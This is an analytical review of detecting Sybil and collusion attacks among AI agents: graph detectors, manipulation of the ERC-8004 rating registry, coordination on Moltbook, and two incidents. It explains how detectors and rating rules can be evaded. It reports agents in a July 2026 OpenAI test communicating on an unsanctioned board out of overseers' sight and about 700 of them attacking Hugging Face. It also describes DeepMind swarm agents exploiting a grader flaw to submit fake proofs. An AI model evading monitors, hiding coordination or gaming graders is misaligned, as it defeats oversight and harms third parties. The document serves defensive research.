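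Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, left out links or staggered its posts. A detector that compared meanings across languages found only the conspicuous campaigns. It also wrongly flagged channels with some political perspectives more often than others, which matters if a platform acts on the flags.

Honest channels were fairly synchronised too. Half of all forwarded messages went out within about two hours of the original, and a tenth within roughly two minutes. On the first day of the war between Iran and Israel in June 2025, the channels posted ten times as many messages about the conflicts as on a typical day that summer. A detector with a short time window would have to distinguish a campaign from people reacting to the same news.

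Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation in which language models ran all the channels. Every detector failed because the ordinary messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than those on the real Telegram. They treat this similarity as a flaw in the simulation. The failure may still be the more relevant result for a market in which every participant is an agent, although agents with many owners and different models would probably be less alike than these simulated channels.

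The study did not test SybilRank, CopyCatch or FRAUDAR. Graph-based methods avoid the problem of reworded text, but they may also be vulnerable. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated bots to form follow links as people do, and found that graph-based detectors became much worse at recognising them.

### What carries over to AI agents

SybilRank depends on fakes having few links to honest accounts. On a social network, each link requires a person to accept a stranger's request, but an agent programmed to answer every message or accept every paying customer forms these links automatically.

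Cao and colleagues simulated an attack in which 5,000 fakes were connected to a sample of 10,000 Facebook users. Just 1,500 links between the two groups, fewer than one for every three fakes, were enough to reduce the chance that a random real user ranked above a random fake to 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Their theorem limits the number of fakes that outrank real users to the order of log n for each such link, where n is the size of the network. Once every fake has its own link to a real user, the theorem no longer rules out all of them outranking real users.

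The method could still work on a graph of links that are hard to obtain. Cao and colleagues suggest using only close friendships. The nearest equivalent among agents might be payments that an established client has rated positively, which AgentValve's flow bound also relies on. Ordinary messages and upvotes would be poor substitutes.

FRAUDAR's resistance to camouflage carries over to agents because it rests on a proof about graphs that doesn't depend on who the raters are. Detecting fraud, however, depends on honest behaviour being less dense than fraud, and agents may differ sharply from people in this respect. Suppose 100 honest agents run on one model and all use and rate the same ten tools, because the model tends to choose them. If nobody else rates those tools, the group scores 1.95, two and a half times as much as the four fake reviewers, and FRAUDAR would return the honest agents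 first. Its theoretical guarantee also weakens, since a fraudulent block can escape detection if it is less dense than the densest honest one.

Agents built on one model may also act at the same moment, for instance when a new tool appears or a scheduled task starts on the hour. If twenty of them adopted and endorsed the same five tools within a week, they would meet CopyCatch's illustrative definition of lockstep. Similar behaviour need not come from a shared model. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites research suggesting that language-model agents can develop shared conventions and biases just by interacting.

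An agent market might need a lower minimum group size for detection, even though this would flag more honest agents. A minimum of 20 accounts suits Facebook, where a few Likes have little effect. In a market where most sellers have only a handful of ratings, five colluding translation agents can dominate one another's scores and go undetected under that minimum. A minimum of five could catch them, but it would also flag many small groups of honest agents with similar habits. It might help to adjust for the model each agent runs on, by checking whether a group's members are more alike than other agents on the same model. None of the three field studies tried this, since they dealt with human platforms.

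Checking the flags would also be harder. Tuenti's reviewers could judge whether a real person was behind an account by comparing the profile photo with the stated age, reading the posts and looking at the account's friends. Agents are all programs, so a reviewer would instead have to find out who controls each agent and whether the endorsements reflected real work, which requires ownership records and evidence of what each job delivered. The sampling methods would transfer easily. A market could check a random sample at each level of a ranking, as Cao and colleagues did, and mix in unflagged agents so that reviewers judge each agent without knowing which were flagged, as Hooi and colleagues did.

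## Measurements of the ERC-8004 agent reputation registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries where AI agents can claim an identity and collect ratings. The first registries went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Anyone can read every rating, so researchers don't need a company's internal data to study how agents' reputations form. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) examines the registries on three blockchains: Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain, and Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. Its dataset contains about 155,000 ratings made up to 13 May 2026.

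### Three registries and one rule against self-review

The identity registry gives each agent a transferable token that can point to a file describing the agent. The reputation registry stores ratings. A third registry, for validation, would record independent checks of an agent's work, such as the result of rerunning a job. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry on a main network during their study, and Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* lists only the other two.

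A rating contains a number, up to two tags for what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with details such as proof of payment. The contract that stores the ratings calculates a score only on request. A client names the reviewers it wants to count, and the contract returns the plain mean of their ratings.

The contract's only rule against self-review is to reject ratings from an agent's registered owner and from any operator the owner has authorised. An owner can get round this by opening another blockchain account, sending it a little money for fees, and rating the agent from there.

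The first draft, *ERC-8004* by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), required an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it. A later draft published by Ethereum kept that requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The contracts that Xiong and colleagues studied have neither restriction. Authorisation made slander harder, because an attacker first had to persuade the target to accept a job. It did little against self-promotion, since an owner could authorise its own fake clients. According to the later draft, authorisation "only partially mitigates spam" because Sybil attacks remain possible.

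The standard leaves this problem to its users. It anticipated that services would emerge to rate the reviewers, so that clients could ignore the unreliable ones. According to CryptoSlate, the newer text requires clients to name the reviewers they want to count and warns that unfiltered summaries are open to Sybil attacks. But a client new to the registry has no obvious way to choose reviewers.

Some services now offer their own scores. The blockchain company Quicknode runs an explorer that combines sub-scores for feedback, validation, Sybil resistance and reliability. Quicknode notes that another service could weight the same records differently and get a different score.

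### What the registries contained

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

Most registrations were placeholders. A single template describing an AI trading agent accounted for 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. Reserving an identity for later use is legitimate, but many placeholders also had ratings. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a description file, so a client could not use the registry to find out what they did or how to contact them.

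Reviewing was also highly concentrated. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 accounts wrote more than 29,000 ratings, an average of 387 each.

### How one rating can move a mean

The contract accepts numbers of almost any size, positive or negative. Suppose ten clients each rate an agent 80. One further rating of 190 lifts the mean to (800 + 190)/11 = 90. In general, an attacker can move the mean of n ratings from m to any target τ with a single rating of

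v = (n + 1)τ − nm

A long record gives an agent little protection against a single extreme rating. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its mean to zero.

Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to move a result as far as they like. If ratings can be arbitrarily large or small, the breakdown point of their mean shrinks towards zero as the number of ratings grows, while that of their median, the middle rating in sorted order, is one half.

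If the contract limited ratings to 100, the attacker would need several of them. The number of perfect ratings needed to raise the mean to τ is

k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

For ten ratings averaging 80 and a target of 90, k is 10. The table compares the mean and the median when all ten honest ratings are exactly 80.

| Fake ratings added | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| One of 190 | 90 | 80 |
| Five of 100 | 86.7 | 80 |
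| Ten of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Eleven of 100 | 90.5 | 100 |

A minority of fake ratings barely moves the median, but once fake ratings outnumber honest ones, the median does worse than a capped mean. Agents averaged only 2.0 ratings on Ethereum and 4.3 on Base, so a handful of fake ratings would usually be a majority.

Ratings outside the 0–100 range were rare, and they do not look like attacks. Xiong and colleagues found 764 ratings above 100 on Base, 730 of them tagged as revenue. The contract's arithmetic makes the single-rating attack possible, but there is little sign in the data that anyone has used it.

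Honest reviewers can distort the mean too, because they use different scales. If an agent has ten ratings of 80 and someone records that it earned $1,640, its mean becomes 222. Another common tag on Base, a vouch, always has the value 1. If an agent has one rating of 100, a vouch lowers its mean to 50.5. A client can restrict the mean to one tag, but scales can differ within a tag too. On Ethereum, some reviewers who used the tag "review" rated agents out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 4 could be a high or a low rating.

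### What a manipulation costs

The typical fee for submitting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Xiong and colleagues treat this as the cost of a typical manipulation, because one rating can move an agent's mean above or below a threshold of 90. Capping ratings at 100 would raise the cost, but not by much. On BNB Smart Chain, an agent with seven ratings averaging 75 would need 11 perfect ratings to reach 90, costing about five cents in fees. If each reviewer counted only once, the attacker would also have to fund 11 accounts.

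The researchers compare these costs with the money agents receive. Among agents on Base with payments that could be traced to them, the median had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of a rating there. But an attacker's profit depends on how much extra business a better score brings, and the researchers did not measure whether clients choose agents by these scores. The low cost would matter much more if clients began to rely on the scores for expensive jobs.

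### Ratings without evidence of a job

A rating's linked file can cite a payment or a task, but the contract doesn't require or check these citations. Of all ratings, 98.7% on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain cited neither a payment nor a task. Among ratings with a readable file, the share was 95.4% on Ethereum and 98.7% on Base.

A reviewer might have hired the agent without citing the payment. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made a payment in the form used by x402, a protocol that lets software pay for services in the digital dollar USDC. Only 6.2% of reviewers had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The test counts a payment to anyone, so these figures may include reviewers who never paid the agent they rated.

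The test is too strict in other respects. It misses ordinary transfers, other currencies and free services, so the paper's statement that the remaining 93.8% had never made a USDC payment on Base is stronger than the test supports. It also misses payments made through a custodian. One builder in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, describes company agents whose payments are signed by a regulated custodian with its own key.

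Some ratings also aren't about a purchase. Tags on Base often concern risk, and several on Ethereum concern whether an agent responds. A monitoring service can test both without hiring the agent. The figures are good evidence that a client cannot verify most ratings, but weaker evidence that the ratings are false.

### Finding reviewers with a common funder

A new blockchain account cannot pay fees until someone sends it some of the network's own currency. Xiong and colleagues therefore traced who first funded each reviewer, to find reviewers that might belong to one party. If account A was the first to fund reviewer B, and B was the first to fund reviewer C, B and C belong to A's cluster. A cluster can also span blockchains if A funded one reviewer on Ethereum and another on Base. The researchers excluded funders that were smart contracts because these are often shared infrastructure.

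| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The roughly 45 flagged accounts on BNB Smart Chain wrote over 28,000 ratings. If the flags are right, most reputations on BNB Smart Chain and Base come entirely from coordinated reviewers. Another table in the paper gives 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4% for the last row, which leads to the same conclusion.

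The effect on the remaining agents is less clear. On Ethereum, flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points in one version of the results and 7 in the other. On BNB Smart Chain, they lowered scores by 9 or 10 points, whereas self-promotion would raise them. On Base, they lowered scores by 0.2 points in one version and 9 in the other. These changes are also hard to interpret because the mean combines numbers on different scales, as Xiong and colleagues argue.

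### Whether unrelated reviewers can share a funder

Two reviewers can have the same funder but different owners. Many people buy cryptocurrency on an exchange, which may send withdrawals to thousands of customers from a few accounts. These are often ordinary accounts rather than smart contracts, so excluding smart contracts would not remove them. Xiong and colleagues describe no step that excludes exchanges. If 3,000 strangers received their first funds from 20 exchange accounts, this method would put every one of them in a cluster.

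A sign-up service could have the same effect. In the study's identity data, an account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. If such a platform also sent its users a little money for their first fees, they would all appear to be one coordinated group.

Applying the same rule to a random sample of Base accounts that have never rated an agent would help show whether the 90.6% rate among reviewers is unusual. That rate would be striking if the rule flagged 20% of the sample, but if it flagged 85%, the result would mostly reflect how people obtain cryptocurrency. Xiong and colleagues report no such comparison and did not check the flags against adjudicated labels, so the false positive rate is unknown.

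Ratings that cite a payment give another reason for caution. On Base, the method flagged 92.6% of them, the same rate as for ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude from this that a cited payment proves nothing, since a reviewer can write anything in that field. But when they looked up 669 cited payment codes on Base, 668 led to a real payment into an escrow, an account that holds a client's money until the job is finished. The method left only 57 of the ratings that cite a payment unflagged, so at least 611 of the flagged ratings cite a real one.

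Some of these reviewers may be honest customers whom the method wrongly flagged, which would count against the detection method. Others may have paid for staged jobs or copied the codes of other people's payments from the public record, and either would count against relying on cited payments as proof. The published figures do not distinguish between these three explanations.

The method can also miss colluders, because an attacker can fund each account from a different source or use a smart contract, which the rule excludes. The clearest case of coordination in the study involved a contract, and Xiong and colleagues had to trace the payments behind it separately to find the operator.

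### What the suspicious groups did

That operator had funded 80 reviewer accounts on Base. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 made no transactions afterwards. Fifty-six accounts had made exactly eight transactions before the ratings. Independent customers are unlikely to behave so uniformly, and the accounts' short lives suggest that someone created them to give these ratings.

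To describe other groups, the researchers calculated two numbers. Fan-out is the number of agents a group rated divided by the number of ratings it wrote. The repeated share is the proportion of ratings that go beyond a reviewer's first for the same agent:

repeated share = 1 − (reviewer–agent pairs / ratings)

On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents. Their fan-out was 3/90, or 0.033. Their repeated share was 0.70, which implies 27 distinct reviewer–agent pairs, so every reviewer rated all three agents, on average more than three times each. Almost 89% of the scores were 100. Someone was probably promoting these agents.

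The largest group on BNB Smart Chain is more ambiguous. Twenty reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, including 6,295 in a single day, so the process was almost certainly automated. But 73% of the scores were 70, which is an odd score for a promoter to give. A service that repeatedly tests agents and posts the results from several accounts could leave a similar record, and Ethereum's later draft provided for monitoring services that rate the same agent many times. Shared funding and repetition can therefore indicate that one party is behind the ratings, but other evidence is needed to determine whether the ratings are dishonest.

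Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) is a rating of agent 1380 on Base, with a score of 100 and a comment that the reputation system in Capminal "backs safer autonomous decision-making". Quicknode also lists a rating of the same agent from ten minutes earlier, with the same score and a comment that the system "supports more secure autonomous decision-making". Neither rating mentions a job. Given their similar wording, the comments probably came from a template or a language model, but they do not show who posted them.

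### How few agents rate one another

In a later study, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David analysed the Ethereum registry up to 9 June 2026 for links between agents. About 95% of agents had no reviewer, 4.3% had one, and only 35 agents had more than four. The study's tables give slightly different totals, 34,338 and 34,019 agents, but the result fits the earlier count by Xiong and colleagues, in which about 5% of the agents on Ethereum had a rating.

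Registered agents rarely rated other registered agents. OB-David interprets this as a sign that people still drive the system, because most ratings came from ordinary accounts. But software can control an ordinary account as easily as a person can, and the standard does not require reviewers to register, so the type of account is weak evidence of whether a human wrote the rating.

In the replies, one reader asked whether agents might be evaluating one another privately and recording only some of the evaluations on the blockchain. OB-David agreed that Ethereum's high fees probably keep some activity off the blockchain, and pointed to the larger number of ratings on Base. The missing ratings limit the study's conclusions about trust between agents in general, but a client that relies on the public record can't use ratings that aren't in it.

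A search for agents that endorse one another would find little here, because most reviewers are accounts outside the agent registry. The suspicious groups consist of many reviewers rating the same few targets, which is the pattern dense-block detection is designed to find. Neither study reports trying dense-block detection on this data.

### Making the scores harder to move

Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the standard's proposers at Ethereum and revised the paper after receiving a response, which they did not publish. The paper ends with seven recommendations for future versions of the standard, none of which they tested.

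The easiest proposal to support is a fixed unit and range for every tag, with one standard tag for an overall rating. The contract would then reject a rating of 190 on a scale of 100, and clients would no longer average revenue with satisfaction. Nuwa, a modified version of the contracts, already limits ratings to between 0 and 100. Another proposal is a standard test of whether an agent is live. This test would hide empty registrations from searches, but an attacker could pass it by publishing a valid file and keeping a simple service online.

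They also recommend replacing the plain mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest ratings, and limiting how much one reviewer can contribute. The limit would have an immediate effect, since one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. The median offers less protection while agents have so few ratings. On Base, five fake ratings would outnumber an average agent's honest ratings and cost less than two cents in rating fees.

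Users in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread proposed marking a score as low-confidence unless it comes from more than ten reviewers and the number of different reviewers divided by the number of ratings exceeds 0.3. The three promoted agents on Ethereum would fail if the nine reviewers were their only ones, because each would have nine reviewers and an average of 30 ratings. However, the promoter could meet both conditions by rating an agent once from each of 11 accounts. Passing would be much harder for honest agents. At most 35 agents on Ethereum could have had more than ten reviewers in June, since all the others had four or fewer.

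### Requiring a payment behind each rating

Xiong and colleagues also recommend that every rating cite a verifiable interaction, such as a settled payment. Strictly requiring this would exclude almost all current ratings. As a first step, the registry could report ratings with and without evidence separately, which would warn clients while keeping all ratings.

It would also be difficult to check. The researchers suggest verifying that the payment went to the rated agent's registered wallet, but 668 of the 669 payments they looked up went to a shared escrow, which later pays the agent at a different address. In their data, none of those addresses matched a registered wallet, so the check would reject all 668. A workable version would need the escrow to certify which client paid which agent, and for which job.

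Even a perfect check would not stop the five translation agents, because they do real jobs for one another. The developer of AgentBond, an escrow and rating system described in the discussion thread, claims that nobody can fake its scores because every data point is a blockchain transaction, but these agents' purchases from one another would be transactions too.

The same problem affects the recommendation that influence should cost more when more money is at stake. One option is to give more weight to ratings that come with larger payments. But if an escrow kept 2% of each payment, an owner could pay its own agent $1,000, get $980 back, and gain the reputation of a $1,000 job for $20. The other option is to require a deposit that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their rating. This could make lying expensive, but it needs a judge who can tell whether a bad review was deserved.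 AgentValve instead limits how much clients have at risk.

### Limits per funder and scores across blockchains

Xiong and colleagues propose limiting the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder as a default defence against Sybil identities. Such limits would have curbed the groups described above, but how well they work depends on the method's false positive rate, which has not been measured. If reviewers with the same funder could together count for at most ten, a thousand unrelated customers who funded their accounts through one exchange would each count for a hundredth of a reviewer. An attacker with ten accounts from ten different funders would have as much influence as all thousand customers combined. Exempting known exchanges would make the limit fairer, but attackers could then fund their accounts through an exchange.

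The last recommendation is to delay sharing scores across blockchains until each registry is more reliable. Scores do not currently carry over from one blockchain to another, and among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.05). *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed add-on, would link an agent's identities on different blockchains. Penalties would stay with the agent even if its owner later removed the link to the blockchain where it had misbehaved. This would close one route to whitewashing, but owners could still use the simpler one of starting again with an entirely new identity.

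A rating on Base costs about a twentieth of one on Ethereum. If a score combined ratings from both chains and weighted them equally, an attacker could buy its reputation on Base and use it on Ethereum.

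## Coordination observed on Moltbook and in the July 2026 OpenAI incident

Moltbook is a Reddit-style social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Researchers can see what agents write to one another there and when, whereas blockchain registries record ratings but not the conversations around them. Several groups have searched Moltbook's records for agents that act together.

### What karma measures on Moltbook

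Agents on Moltbook post and comment in topic-based communities, and they vote posts and comments up or down. Posts with higher scores appear more prominently, and each agent has a karma total that serves as its reputation. Many agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. These agents fetch a checklist from Moltbook, every 30 minutes by default, and work through it (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, *Form Without Function*, 2026).

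The researchers collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. Posts received 3,156,630 upvotes and 19,340 downvotes, so 0.6% of votes were negative, compared with 10–20% on Reddit. Comments received 1,084 downvotes in total, and 97.3% of comments had no upvotes.

A reputation score built from these votes would barely separate good agents from bad ones. With so few negative votes, almost any agent with many votes would have a Beta score close to 1. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the missing votes to the checklist, which made commenting a routine step but voting only a suggestion. If they are right, the lack of downvotes is weak evidence of what agents thought of one another's work.

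Karma was also almost unrelated to activity, with a correlation of 0.05. The agent with the most karma, about 235,000, had written only four posts. The researchers conclude that such totals were allocated from outside, but forged votes are another possibility. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers nine days of early activity, when the highest-scoring post had 730,718 upvotes, or about 27 for each of the 27,269 agents observed. Another post described a flaw in the voting system and included working code to exploit it. In the 40-day dataset, which includes those nine days, no post has more than 7,858 upvotes, so the platform may have removed the excess. Neither study traces the votes to particular agents.

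### Many agents on one post

*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) turns 30 days of Moltbook activity into an interaction graph with 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. It defines a coordination episode as at least five agents commenting on or upvoting the same item within ten minutes, and merges overlapping windows into one episode. Unlike CopyCatch, this rule does not require the same accounts to act together repeatedly, so one busy post is enough to produce an episode.

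This is a loose test on a site where agents respond so quickly. Among posts that received comments in the 40-day dataset, the median wait for the first comment was 55 seconds. Suppose 1,000 unconnected agents each check the feed every 30 minutes, with their checks spread evenly over time, and each has a 2% chance of commenting on the top post. In any ten minutes, about 333 of them check the feed and about seven comment, so the post meets the rule without any coordination.

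Mukherjee and colleagues found 5,479 episodes on posts, with an average of 8.78 agents each, and report that 98.33% lasted less than 24 hours. Much of this brevity follows from the rule, because an episode could last a whole day only through an unbroken chain of bursts, and the average post in the dataset has fewer than two comments. The reported durations are also inconsistent. If 1.67% of episodes lasted at least 24 hours, they alone would bring the average to at least 24 minutes, but the paper gives an average of four minutes.

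### How much of the 506% gap comes from the definition

The researchers matched coordinated posts with other posts from the same community and a similar time. They then compared the number of comments and upvotes in the first five days:

lift = 100 × (coordinated average − control average) / control average

The main result, a 506% lift in interaction (about six times as much), is the highest from the six settings tested.

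| Agents required | Time window | Post episodes | Lift in early interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 minutes | 7,485 | 487% |
| 3 | 10 minutes | 5,010 | 436% |
| 5 | 5 minutes | 3,040 | 413% |
| 5 | 10 minutes | 5,479 | 506% |
| 7 | 5 minutes | 3,211 | 402% |
| 7 | 10 minutes | 2,058 | 352% |

The table shows 5,010 for three agents and 5,479 for five. This is puzzling because any post that attracts five agents in ten minutes has also attracted three, so the looser rule should catch at least as many posts. Merging could explain the difference if the figures are counts of episodes, but elsewhere the paper gives 5,479 as the number of posts.

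The larger problem is that the comparison uses the same interactions to select the coordinated posts and to measure their success. A post counts as coordinated only if at least five agents have already interacted with it. If the 5,479 episodes concern different posts and consist of comments, those posts have at least 48,100 comments in total. The remaining 52,000 or so posts then average at most 1.03 comments each. Comparing 8.78 comments per coordinated post with 1.03 gives a lift of about 750%, even if no agent commented on the coordinated posts after the burst.

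The definition alone could therefore produce a larger gap than the one reported. The reported gap may be smaller because the control posts came from busier communities than the average post. A fairer test would count only later interactions by agents outside the burst, and would compare posts that had a burst with posts that received just as many comments more slowly.

One X account, belonging to Moltbook's creator, was linked to 2,328 agents. These agents appeared in many episodes, but the researchers say he made them for maintenance and testing. When they excluded known system-linked activity, the number of coordinated posts fell from 5,479 to 2,375 and the lift fell from 506% to 365%.

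A separate measure, based on 31 snapshots of the site's feeds, avoids the double counting. Coordinated posts appeared in the snapshots 243% more often than the controls. But the snapshots contain only 3,100 sightings of posts in total. The paper says that 87% of coordinated posts appeared at least once, which would require almost 4,800 sightings for 5,479 posts. Either the visibility result comes from a smaller sample, or one of the figures is wrong.

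The graph may also lack individual upvotes, the most direct form of endorsement, although the published design includes them. It has 158,924 engagement links, almost exactly the number of posts and comments combined (158,965), which leaves little or no room for upvotes. A group that only upvoted its members' posts would probably be missing from the graph.

### Similar names and shared schedules

Zhang and colleagues looked for agents that shared an operator rather than for busy posts. They used four signals: identical text, activity at the same times, names that differ only in a number, and replies to the agent's own posts. Of the agents they observed, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one signal.

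To compare two agents' schedules, the researchers divided time into ten-minute windows. They calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of windows in which both agents were active divided by the number in which at least one was. The most similar pair were both active in 61 of 64 windows, a similarity of 0.953, and 160 pairs exceeded 0.5.

A shared scheduler can produce such overlaps by chance. Two unconnected agents that post at every 30-minute check have a one-in-three chance of always posting in the same ten-minute windows, which would give them a similarity of 1. The agents' owners may also have installed the same software with the same settings.

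The names are better evidence of common ownership. The researchers found 301 clusters of similar names, 15 of them with ten or more variants, and the largest had 141. Strangers would probably not number their agents in one series. But an operator could hide its Sybil identities by choosing unrelated names. The names also don't show whether the agents endorsed one another.

The other signals are weaker. One text appeared 2,411 times under 136 names, but it was a machine-readable command for creating a crypto token, and unconnected agents using it may have had to post the same words. Replying to one's own post is normal on a forum, and 1,183 agents did it, so this signal alone could account for up to a third of those flagged. Only 20 agents showed three or more signals. The paper's claim that nearly one agent in seven was part of a coordinated campaign is therefore too strong.

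Agents rarely replied to those who had replied to them. In the nine-day data, 4.1% of links between agents were reciprocal, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3% over 40 days, compared with the 22% they cite for follows on Twitter. A pair that constantly exchanges replies is therefore easy to find. In *MoltGraph*, one agent sent another 137 direct replies and received 123. But the two may simply have been talking. The low figures also count replies, not upvotes, so they do not show that mutual upvoting was rare.

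### The people behind the accounts

Some apparent coordination between agents may come from one person instructing several of them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a finding by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. That is an average of 88 agents per account, although most of the agents probably never posted. The site's exposed database also allowed people to post as any agent.

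Li measured how regularly each agent posted to try to separate scheduled posts from those a person had prompted. The measure was the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 14.5 hours also average four hours but give 1.52.

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classes the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. The rest scored in between. The other 82% of agents that posted had too few posts to classify.

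However, irregular timing is doubtful evidence of human involvement. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents, often with less than a minute between actions, and concluded that scripts were working in bursts. Unlike Li, they counted comments as well as posts, but a script that posts in bursts would also get a high score under Li's method.

Li's main check uses an outage of about two days, after which every agent needed new login details. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But Li writes elsewhere in the paper that scheduled agents resumed before human operators did, and owners had to restore access for both. Without a set of agents whose operation is known, the 54.8% figure is an estimate based on one disputed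 signal.

The evidence of coordination is stronger for four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments Li collected in the early period. Almost all of this activity took place on 5 February. Two or more of the accounts commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. Three of the four had also written posts with more than 585,000 upvotes in the nine-day data.

Li believes that one person controlled all four accounts, though his text analysis found their comments more varied than usual and suggested either several operators or deliberate variation. Independent scripts that read the same list of new posts might also comment within seconds of each other. Comparing these accounts with other high-volume accounts would help show how unusual the 12-second gap was.

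### Testing detectors on later data

Mukherjee and colleagues offer *MoltGraph* as a dataset on which others can test detectors, but publish no detector scores themselves. They warn against splitting the dataset into training and test data at random. For example, if a researcher put a random 80% of the token command's 2,411 copies in the training set, the other 482 or so would land in the test set. A detector that had merely memorised the text would recognise all of them, so its high score would not show whether it could detect the next campaign.

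Training a detector on earlier weeks and testing it on later ones is harder and more realistic than testing on a random sample. After 5 February, the share of comments from Li's four accounts fell to 0.5%, and other accounts with different timing took their place, including one that typically left three seconds between comments. A detector trained to find 12-second gaps would have done well on a random sample of the early data but missed the new accounts. Researchers can also hold back whole communities for testing, so that the detector cannot rely on the habits of a few busy groups.

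Even a careful split needs reliable labels, and no one has adjudicated those in *MoltGraph*. *MoltGraph* labels a post as suspicious if Moltbook marked it as spam and enough agents interacted with it in a short time, and an agent as suspicious if it repeatedly took part in such bursts. All other agents count as non-positive, but no one has verified that they are honest.

A detector could match these labels well by learning the rule that produced them. If the spam flags missed a subtle group, a detector that found it would be penalised for false alarms. Researchers can therefore use the dataset to compare how well detectors reproduce a moderation rule, but not to estimate how many colluders they catch or how many honest agents they flag, an error that matters most where colluders are rare.

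### A message board that no detector was recording

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later investigated what happened. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

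The agents were not trying to raise one another's trust scores, but the incident shows that every graph method in this field is limited to the channels it records. An interaction graph built from approved channels would have shown these 1,200 agents as unconnected points. SybilRank, GroupGuard and a neural network would all have had no links to analyse, however accurate they were on complete data.

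The investigators could reconstruct the activity because the board left records, but their data was incomplete. METR notes that agents also used smaller boards and that a small fraction of the relevant communication is missing from its data. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that in September volunteers found more sites where agents had gathered. On Moltbook, the public record itself was incomplete, since 39% of the comments Li collected had no author's name.

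Hidden channels weaken some defences more than others. If the five translation agents planned their scheme on a private board, a detector that scans their market messages would miss the plan. But they could raise their public scores only by leaving ratings that the market counts, so the market would still have a record of those ratings and the jobs behind them. Defenders could search that record for dense groups, or cap the ratings' effect with a flow bound, without finding the conversation.

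### Agents that reported cheating peers

Other agents may notice misconduct that a detector misses. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind describe such a case in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). They asked 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents could send direct messages, post on a public board and read accepted proofs in a shared library. The paper was covered by tbreak and by The Next Web in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

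After the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems, one found a flaw in the automatic grader. Its fake proofs entered the library, where others copied the method, and within half an hour the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34. The agents fell into four groups:

| Response | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Reported the cheating or resisted it | 24% |
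| Never noticed | 62% |

Among the agents that noticed, 24 objected and 14 cheated. Some objectors, unprompted, warned their peers, filed a bug report or organised a boycott. They objected even though the rules favoured cheating by closing each problem permanently after the first accepted proof. By contrast, Moltbook's agents almost never downvoted.

The reports did not stop the cheating. The agents sent them to a feedback service that nobody monitored during the run, and the researchers read them only afterwards. Some agents switched to cheating after seeing that others faced no consequences. A market that relied on peer reports would need someone to act on them quickly.

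It would also need a way to tell honest reports from slander. Here the evidence was in a public library, and one agent confirmed the flaw by building a test file. A complaint about a translation would be harder to verify. The five translation agents would have no reason to report one another, and an outside client might see only good reviews. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs but gives no rate of false accusations.

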